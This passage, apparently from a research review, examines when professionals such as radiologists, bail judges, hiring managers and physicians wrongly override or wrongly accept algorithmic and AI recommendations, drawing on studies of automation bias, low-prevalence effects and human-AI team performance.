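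The quality of the prediction did matter. When the AI was within 20 points of the specialists' average, seeing its prediction reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, seeing its prediction increased their error by almost 17 points, though only 371 readings fell in this group, compared with 176,130 in the accurate group. Overestimates also did more harm than underestimates of the same size. Radiologists who gave the AI little weight on average still could not screen out its worst mistakes, which suggests poor discrimination as well as a badly placed threshold.

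Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed all 227 radiologists and found that confidence helps explain who gains from AI. He measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and their accuracy without AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, a gap one standard deviation smaller went with a gain about half a percentage point larger. This difference is as large as the average gain in his data, where accuracy on yes-or-no answers rose from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, but this became clear only when he took confidence into account.

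This fits the experiments in which overconfident people neglected a useful formula, but Martin's result is only a correlation. It was no longer significant when he used a finer measure of the confidence gap or looked only at a group of 140 radiologists.

### The human alone or the AI alone

Agarwal and colleagues then asked whether the radiologist, the AI, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction should decide each case. Their rule assigns cases based on the AI's prediction, before any radiologist has looked at the image. It weighs the harm from errors against about $10 of radiologist time per patient and counts a false alarm as roughly half as bad as a missed finding.

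For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%, and they should read most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, the version of this rule that minimizes harm from errors reduces that harm and saves an average of $4.90 of the $10 reading cost per case.

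Because of these two mistakes, there are few cases in which a radiologist working with the AI does better than either alone. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction helps the radiologist, but the radiologist gives it too little weight, so the AI alone does better. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes their judgments worse. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly should see the prediction in many more cases, especially when missing a finding would do serious harm.

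This rule would prevent most correct overrides as well as most wrongful ones, because the person who decides a case would rarely have an AI answer to replace. In the cases that the AI decides alone, nobody would use the patient's clinical history, which was the only thing in the experiment that improved radiologists' estimates on average.

The split of cases between radiologists and AI also depends on the AI. The image model dates from 2019 and gave the radiologists only probabilities, without reasons or marks on the image. A more accurate model would take over more of the cases, and radiologists might weight it differently. An AI that could read the clinical history would remove part of the reason for involving radiologists.

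The weight radiologists give AI predictions can also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed a hospital system where an AI flags possible blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned how reliable the flags were, or they may have become more deferential. Either way, weights estimated from an experiment with an unfamiliar AI may not apply to the same radiologists after two years of using it.

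## What records of professional overrides show

The most detailed records of professional overrides come from courts and companies, and they mostly contradict the expectation that professionals make better overrides at work than in experiments. One reason for that expectation is that a bad override at work has consequences, whereas the radiologists in that experiment were reading scans of past patients and could not harm anyone by misjudging the AI. Another is that professionals may have more private information at work.

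### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges to predict which defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The researchers call either outcome misconduct. The algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants and detaining the rest.

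Judges also received a report containing facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and any warning from a pretrial officer about mental illness or a threat to others. They generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of the people it recommended detaining. (A defendant who couldn't pay bail counts as detained.)

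It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right. If a judge jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done if free. Angelova and colleagues first assumed that none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, then that all of them would have. Across these two assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

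Judges do see what happens after they release someone, but the outcome is misleading. The averages in the paper imply that about 29% of the people judges released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct, compared with about 14% of those they released in line with it. So a judge who overrides a "detain" recommendation will see no misconduct about seven times in ten, even though the person she released was about twice as likely to commit it as those she releases on the algorithm's advice. The algorithm recommends detention for the riskiest defendants, most of whom would cause no trouble. A judge may agree with it about how risky a defendant is but be willing to accept more risk.

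Angelova and colleagues set aside such differences in leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants, they compare those 85 with the 85 who have the lowest risk scores. Her overrides add information if the defendants she released commit less misconduct than the algorithm's 85, and add error if they commit more. In signal detection terms, the comparison holds the threshold fixed and tests discrimination.

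That still requires knowing how the algorithm's 85 would have behaved, including those the judge jailed. The court's rota helps because defendants went before whichever judge was on shift. People arrested at the same time and place therefore faced a strict or lenient judge more or less by chance, which economists call quasi-random assignment. Because each judge saw a similar mix of people, the behaviour of defendants released by a judge who freed nearly everyone with a low score shows how nearly all such people behave, including the ones a stricter judge would have jailed.

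For each judge, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against the share released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 13.8% of those the algorithm recommended releasing. A judge who releases about 84.5% of defendants therefore does better than the algorithm if fewer than 13.8% of them commit misconduct. A judge who chose whom to release at random would expect a rate of 14.7%. The researchers repeated the estimate at other score cutoffs.

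### Worse than a coin

Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. After allowing for chance in each judge's figures, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random.

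The overall misconduct rates show how this can happen. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released. Taken at face value, these rates imply that the jailed defendants were safer than the released ones. The gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate, so the evidence for this is weak, but the rates give no sign that the judges were good at identifying dangerous defendants.

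The judges probably didn't do worse because they had other aims. By law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests, only missed court dates, or the estimated social cost of each offense. They were also similar within groups of defendants of the same race, age or education. The extended line is a more serious worry, because the method depends on guessing how the last few defendants would have behaved. Several judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so there was little to guess. When Angelova and colleagues stopped the line at the most lenient judge and made the most favorable assumption about everyone beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

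The estimate that 10% of judges beat the algorithm has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the data don't firmly rule out that none did. Differences in skill between judges do seem to be real, though. Judges whose misconduct rates were one percentage point further above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases were, on average, about 0.7 points further above it in the second half.

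The algorithm was also a simple points system. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues then divided the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and the defendants in those cases had similar risk scores and were similar on the facts the algorithm uses. Years of experience and political affiliation made no significant difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

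This is hard to explain by looking only at how readily people override the algorithm. If weaker judges simply distrusted it more, they should have overridden it more. Instead, the groups differed in which people they chose to jail or release. To narrow down why, the researchers trained one model per group to imitate its decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used everything beyond those inputs, including private information.

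For example, the weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or who lived out of state, though Angelova and colleagues say neither is particularly predictive of misconduct. The weaker judges were also more willing than the better ones to release people with an aggravating factor on file, which is predictive. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when deciding on cash bail, and less to race.

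So private information can make overrides worse. A judge who learns that a defendant has no phone has accurate information that the algorithm lacks, but she would probably decide better without it.

The better judges were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. These orders may themselves have kept people out of trouble, in which case a judge could beat the algorithm without being any better at predicting who was dangerous. The researchers also grouped the judges by the same results they then compared, so luck probably exaggerates the gap between the groups.

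### Is a reaction to a violent arrest algorithm aversion?

After judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released unrelated defendants 5.4 percentage points less often over the next four shifts, though the effect had faded by the fourth. It mostly affected low-risk defendants, so harsh overrides of the algorithm rose by about 5 percentage points. If the additional people detained were typical low-risk defendants, about 86% of these detentions were wrongful, since only about 14% of that group would have committed misconduct.

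This closely resembles the burst of overrides that algorithm aversion predicts after a visible error, but the arrest may not have been the algorithm's error. A different judge had usually released the man, perhaps against the algorithm's advice. Overall release rates also fell, although a judge who had lost faith in the scores would have less reason to jail the people the scores flagged.

Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. Distrust of the score wouldn't explain this difference, because the score doesn't use race. Angelova and colleagues think the judges were overreacting to a vivid recent event, which made defendants seem more dangerous, especially those who resembled the people usually arrested for such crimes. That seems right, although fear of blame could contribute. Albright also found signs of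 this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, where recommendations seemed to change the repercussions judges face for certain bail decisions.

Angelova and colleagues find a drop of 5.6 points among the weaker judges and none among the better ones. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Fear of defendants and distrust of an algorithm can look the same to an auditor reading an override log.

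### Managers who hire against the test

Employers have a similar gap in their records, because they can't observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs resembling data entry or call-center work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was the firms' main problem. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were spent in paid training.

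An "exception" means hiring a yellow applicant while a green one is not hired, or a red one while a yellow or green one is not. Some managers have more chances to make exceptions than others, so Hoffman and colleagues divide each manager's exceptions by the most that manager could have made. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has hired a yellow ahead of two greens, which counts as two exceptions. If the manager had hired both yellows, each would have been hired ahead of three greens, for a total of six exceptions. The manager's exception rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The average across the firms was 22%.

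Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people whose job stays were 6–7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed at least as long. The firms gained from the test on average, but locations that made many exceptions gained much less.

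A manager could still have made many exceptions because her green applicants were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues check this with applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later, since their time in the job can be observed. Greens and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed 12–14% longer than the red did. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but this estimate is very imprecise. The passed-over applicants are an unusual group, since they were still available and the manager eventually wanted them. Even so, the manager's first choices didn't stay longer, as they should have if she had good private information.

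The records don't include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had turned the job down looks like an exception. The researchers control for local labor markets and average over many hiring rounds, which should remove much of this problem but perhaps not all. They also checked whether managers were choosing workers who would leave sooner but produce more. In the firms that recorded output per hour, they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

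The hiring data can't show why managers overrode the algorithm. Some may have overrated their own eye for talent, and others may have hired people they liked, without any view about who would stay. Both hurt the firm, but only the first is a failure of judgment about the algorithm.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

Sales forecasts are easier to check, because the sales figures come in whether or not anyone changed the forecast. In many companies, software produces a first forecast and planners adjust it for things they think it has missed, such as a coming promotion. This private information is often good.

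But a good reason for adjusting a forecast doesn't guarantee that the adjustment will improve it. Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 and the planner raises this to 1,200 because of a promotion. The adjustment helps only if sales exceed 1,100, the halfway point. If the promotion brings in 80 extra sales, the planner was right that it would raise sales, but the adjustment increased the error from 80 to 120. In general, an adjustment improves a forecast only if the true change is more than half as large as the planner's adjustment.

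In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from supply-chain companies. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) had earlier written about four such companies in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. They complained that planners adjusted far too much and asked whether forecasts would be any worse if planners made half as many changes.

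Optimism about sales explains the difference between upward and downward adjustments better than distrust of the software does. Distrust alone would give a planner no reason to err upward in particular. A planner who is hopeful about a product would probably discount a colleague's gloomy forecast too.

The planners' record is better than the judges', however. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. That benefit is modest, but it suggests that planners' private information does some good.

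### When professionals override the right cases

The best evidence in favor of human reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. For a time, a glitch caused the system to display wrong scores for some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

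These screeners overrode the score more often when it was faulty, so they had some ability to tell bad scores from good ones. Neither a general dislike of algorithms nor a general deference to them would produce that pattern. This doesn't show that the screeners improved on the tool when it was working. Someone who has heard the caller describe a serious injury may easily notice that a low score makes no sense, but a working algorithm's errors may be much less obvious. Screeners who catch a glitch may also make many wrongful overrides in other cases.

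The evidence on doctors' departures from written guidelines, which are rules rather than predictions, is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat in which measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors presumably aren't careless about their own families, so some of these departures may reflect expertise.

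### Teams against the better of the two

The records from courts and firms cover a few occupations and fairly simple algorithms. Experiments cover many more tasks and also measure how well the person and the AI each do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

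The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people were the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe found both patterns across tasks that used the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
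|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The people made the final decision, so the gap between the last two columns is the difference between their successful and wrongful overrides. Per 100 cases, people made four more wrongful overrides than successful ones on hotel reviews, and 17 more successful overrides than wrongful ones on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers would have trouble spotting the mistakes of an AI that has become better than them at the task, because spotting those mistakes takes the same skill.

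Comparing combinations with "the better of the two" makes them look somewhat worse than they are, because researchers pick the better one after seeing the results, and sometimes it was just lucky. This bias can hardly explain the difference between the hotel review and bird results.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The uncertainty ranges for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so there's no good evidence that the shortfall has grown, but it clearly persists with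 newer AI.

This is the broadest evidence on what happens when people edit or reject a language model's work. Encouragingly, experiments on people recruited through online task platforms may understate what professionals can gain from AI, because those people gained less than other participants did. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Neither comparison was randomized. The pooled measures include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and some of the shortfall of 0.35 must come from people who accepted bad answers, so it can't be converted into a number of wrongful overrides.

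### When the expert's answer is the wrong one

To count wrongful overrides, researchers need a way to tell whether the human or the AI was right. In bail, hiring and sales, they can eventually check against what happened, at least in some cases. In science and much of medicine, another expert usually judges who was right, which becomes a problem once the AI is better than the experts.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with a definite answer that is very hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Its score looked lower at first because several of those 49 answers disagreed with the physicists' solutions. When the researchers went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in these solutions, and each corrected solution matched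 the AI's answer.

Here a program compared the AI's answers with the experts', so no one was reviewing the AI's work in the ordinary sense. But a physicist who had checked one of those answers against her own careful calculation would have had good reason to override it, and she would have been wrong. With an AI that is right 49 times out of 50, the break-even ratio is 49, and her error rate matters a great deal. If she errs in 8% of cases, the AI errs in 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the AI is the correct one in about 81% of the cases where exactly one of them is right.

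A larger audit suggests that these cases weren't isolated. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty and graduate researchers review 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks, mostly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers attributed only 19 to the model. In 95 cases, the answer was right and the grading was wrong. For example, one grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same number.

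The other 194 cases involved a faulty question or a faulty official answer. The model wasn't necessarily right in all of them, since an ambiguous question may have no right answer. The auditors also saw the model's answers while they worked, and some may have agreed with it because its derivations were fluent. Ansari and colleagues did have experts work out their own solutions for one of the benchmarks, whose official answers weren't available to them. Judged against those solutions, the model got about 83% right before anyone repaired a question, compared with a reported 32% on a slightly larger set.

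This is a reason for caution about override audits in fields where only experts can say what is correct. If a hospital asks a second radiologist to check the first one's overrides, and both make the same mistake, the audit will record a wrongful override as correct. The ranking of the radiologists against the AI already depended heavily on whose reading set the standard. Chandra and colleagues discovered the physicists' mistakes because they checked both answers when the physicists and the AI disagreed, which reviewers of override logs are rarely required to do.

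## When professionals accept AI output that is wrong

Doctors in several recent experiments accepted AI output they should have rejected, whereas judges and hiring managers mostly erred by overriding recommendations they should have followed. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians a set of incorrect AI classifications and enough evidence to discover that they were wrong. Most continued to trust the classifications.

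### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

The physicians, who signed up online and reported their own profession, treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly sorted the patients into 30 who were highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 who were not. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

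The patients' labels made no difference to their recovery rates in either experiment. In the first (105 physicians), 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second (118 physicians), 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked on each group, from 0 to 100. The right answer was the difference between the two recovery rates, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

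| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: given the drug | 89% | 56% | 0.91 |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 0.70 |
| Experiment 2: given the drug | 78% | 37% | 0.95 |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0.69 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' average rating of the drug was almost exactly right for the "low sensitivity" group and too high for the other group. Yet they withheld it from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, compared with 3 of the 30 others. Since the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, that difference meant about five fewer recoveries.

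The physicians' choices made the AI look right. At those dosing rates, about 19 of the "high sensitivity" patients recover and only 14 of the others, purely because more of the first group got the drug. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. In the second experiment, the two groups recovered equally often, but a physician who treated 78% of the "high sensitivity" group saw about 16 treated patients recover and had only six or seven untreated ones for comparison.

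Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. In practice, doctors also have a patient's history to guide them. This lack of information makes the physicians' dosing decisions easier to excuse than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

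### Mammogram readers with and without the AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had already shown how strongly wrong suggestions can affect specialists. In their experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

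When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. These figures don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread without any suggestion.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They had missed 29% of these cancers without the AI, and the AI's failure to mark them seems to have added another 32 percentage points. *The message matters* cites several earlier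 experiments in which readers also did worse with computer prompts that failed to mark a cancer than with no prompts at all.

On the AI's 14 false alarms, though, the readers improved, correctly clearing 21% of these cases unaided and 39% with the AI. One possible explanation is that the AI gave each mark a suspicion score, and low scores reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

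### Flawed advice from a language model

A language model's output can include arguments for a wrong answer, which might make the error harder to reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted the model.

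Physicians who received error-free AI advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose advice was flawed in some cases. If the second group did as well as the first on its three cases with sound advice, it was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, a drop of nearly 29 points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of that drop may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice.

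Other doctors have resisted bad advice better. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople worked from medical images with an AI's help. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more.

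Experience helps, but it doesn't reliably protect people from accepting wrong AI output. Taib's readers were veterans, and the physicians in Vinas's experiments had worked for more than ten years on average. Experience may help mostly when the doctor has seen a similar case before, which is impossible with an invented disease.

### Why did they accept it?

These studies record the same mistake, but it can have several causes. One possible cause is algorithm appreciation, the preference for algorithmic advice that Logg and colleagues found in laypeople, but the evidence for it here is weak. None of these experiments tested whether participants would accept the same wrong output if they were told it came from a colleague. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in laypeople without describing the labels as an AI's work. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their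 attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. The internal medicine doctors in the consultation study adopted advice about equally often whether they believed it came from an AI or a specialist. Doctors may believe a classification because it looks official, whoever made it.

Reviewers can also accept wrong output because they look less carefully once an AI has reported, even if they distrust it. Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes and found that on the cancers the AI missed, they fixed on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Another eye-tracking study, described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI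 has flagged the right place, but radiologists could miss a cancer elsewhere.

Still, a 6% drop in fixations looks too small to explain a fall in detection from 71% to 39%. The readers probably looked at some of the missed cancers and dismissed them. Reduced checking also can't easily explain why someone accepts a false alarm, since the AI's mark shows the reader where to look. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, including some on which an AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

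The two causes can also occur in the same person. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some said the output showed them something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason.

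People can quickly stop checking AI output. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects that weren't visible on the surface. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the pattern resembles the short burst of suspicion that algorithm aversion predicts. Here the suspicion was useful because there was another error to find.

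### Why rare errors slip through

A third cause is that people tend to miss things they seldom see. This would affect even a reviewer who had no opinion about AI and checked every case with equal care. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumor in a scan. Each comparison was between a condition where the target was present about half the time and one where it was rare, usually present in 2–5% of cases. In some of the experiments they cite, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40%.

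When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from non-targets didn't change significantly. Their threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, so they wanted much more evidence before reporting a target. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, which suggests that this average is somewhat too high. Radiologists and airport screeners weren't significantly less affected than novices. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found that mammogram readers missed cancers when 1% of cases contained one, though readers had found the same cancers when half of the cases did.

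When someone reviews an AI's output, the AI's mistakes are the rare targets. As mistakes become rarer, the reviewer's override threshold rises, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes get through. Some of this is good judgment, since even the ideal reviewer in the earlier example lets through 49% of mistakes when the AI errs 20% of the time and 97% when it errs 1% of the time. But when a missed tumor is far worse than a needless follow-up, a reviewer who lets the threshold rise this way will harm patients.

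Feedback strengthens the effect. Caruso and colleagues found that people who learned the right answer after every case shifted their thresholds almost one standard deviation more than people who got no feedback. When people search for something rare, most of the feedback confirms that nothing was there. In the same way, a reviewer who hears that the AI was right 99 times in a row has 99 reasons not to override it. Feedback can therefore lower the override threshold just after a visible error and raise it during a long run of correct answers. Both shifts should be smaller in reviewers who rarely learn the outcome.

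In screening mammography, the AI rarely misses a cancer, because cancer is rare and the AI finds most of it. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled studies of real screening examinations and put false negatives at 0.02–0.12% of examinations, depending on how readily the AI flagged cases. A reader would therefore meet a cancer that the AI had missed once in roughly 800 to 5,000 examinations. False alarms occurred in 11–72% of examinations, so readers would get frequent practice at dismissing them.

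Rarity can't explain the fall from 71% to 39% in Taib's experiment, because the readers saw the same cases both times. In a real clinic, rarity would add to that fall.

There is less direct evidence that people catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as those errors become rarer. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* varied how often automated advice was right. People rejected 12% of correct advice from the less reliable system and 7% from the more reliable one. They also rejected wrong advice less often when the system was more reliable, but only in the condition with the fullest explanations, and the difference wasn't significant overall. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from earlier research that as automation improves, people rely on it more but fall further short of relying on it enough. If so, wrongful overrides will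 remain common even with very accurate AI.

### Both errors side by side

Few experiments report how the same professionals handled both right and wrong outputs, but Dratsch and colleagues do. When the suggested rating was right, any wrong rating was a wrongful override. When the suggestion was wrong, a wrong rating usually meant a missed override, though some radiologists may have rejected the suggestion and chosen another wrong rating. The row for the language-model trial uses the estimate above, and its figure for wrongful overrides is a maximum because some physicians never consulted the AI.

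| Reviewers | Wrong when the AI was right | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrongful / missed per 100 cases in the experiment | Wrongful / missed per 100 if the AI erred 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 80% | 14 / 24 | 19 / 4 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 19% | 75% | 13 / 23 | 18 / 4 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 18% | 55% | 12 / 16 | 17 / 3 |
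| Physicians with a language model (estimate) | 10% | 38% | 5 / 19 | 9 / 2 |

Missed overrides were more frequent than wrongful overrides in all four groups, but only because the researchers had made so many of the AI's outputs wrong (30% in Dratsch's test set and half in the flawed arm of the trial). If the rates at which participants accepted wrong outputs and overrode correct ones stayed the same, wrongful overrides would become more frequent once the AI was wrong less than about 20–25% of the time. At a 5% error rate, they would be about five or six times as common as missed overrides.

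The figures in the last column depend on reviewers keeping the same habits, and research on rare targets suggests that they would become more deferential. But if the AI errs in 5 cases out of 100, there can be at most 5 missed overrides. Missed overrides would outnumber wrongful ones at that rate only if these radiologists cut their wrongful overrides from nearly a fifth of right outputs to about a twentieth.

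None of these experiments measured harm to patients. If every error is equally harmful, missed overrides did more total harm in the experiments, but wrongful overrides would do more if the AI's error rate were 5%. Even at that rate, missed overrides would do more total harm if each were more than about six times as harmful as a wrongful one. They may well be that harmful when the AI wrongly reports "clear", but a reader who wrongly overrides a correct flag can also miss a cancer.

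Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 40 have cancer, the 0.4% prevalence that Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe assumes for North America in comments to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The AI flags 30 of the cancers and misses ten. If the missing flags lower detection of those ten by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's experiment, about three more cancers go undetected. A reader who dismissed one in ten of the correct flags would also miss about three cancers. Taib and colleagues' abstract gives no figure for dismissed correct flags.

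### What planted errors do to the results

Researchers plant errors because a nearly perfect AI would give participants little chance to show either skepticism or over-reliance. For this reason, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, gave their high-school volunteers an AI that was right only 70% of the time. But by planting errors, researchers largely determine how many missed overrides they can find. In Taib's test set, 23% of the cases were cancers that the AI had missed, about 190 times the highest rate in real screening.

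Planting errors can also distort the rate of missed overrides, and the direction is hard to predict. People who see many errors should become more suspicious, so a test with planted errors may understate how often they would miss a rare one. But researchers may choose errors that are unusually hard to catch, which would overstate it.

Experiments that use only good advice, such as Logg and colleagues' photo task, can show how often people wrongly override advice but not how often they wrongly accept it.

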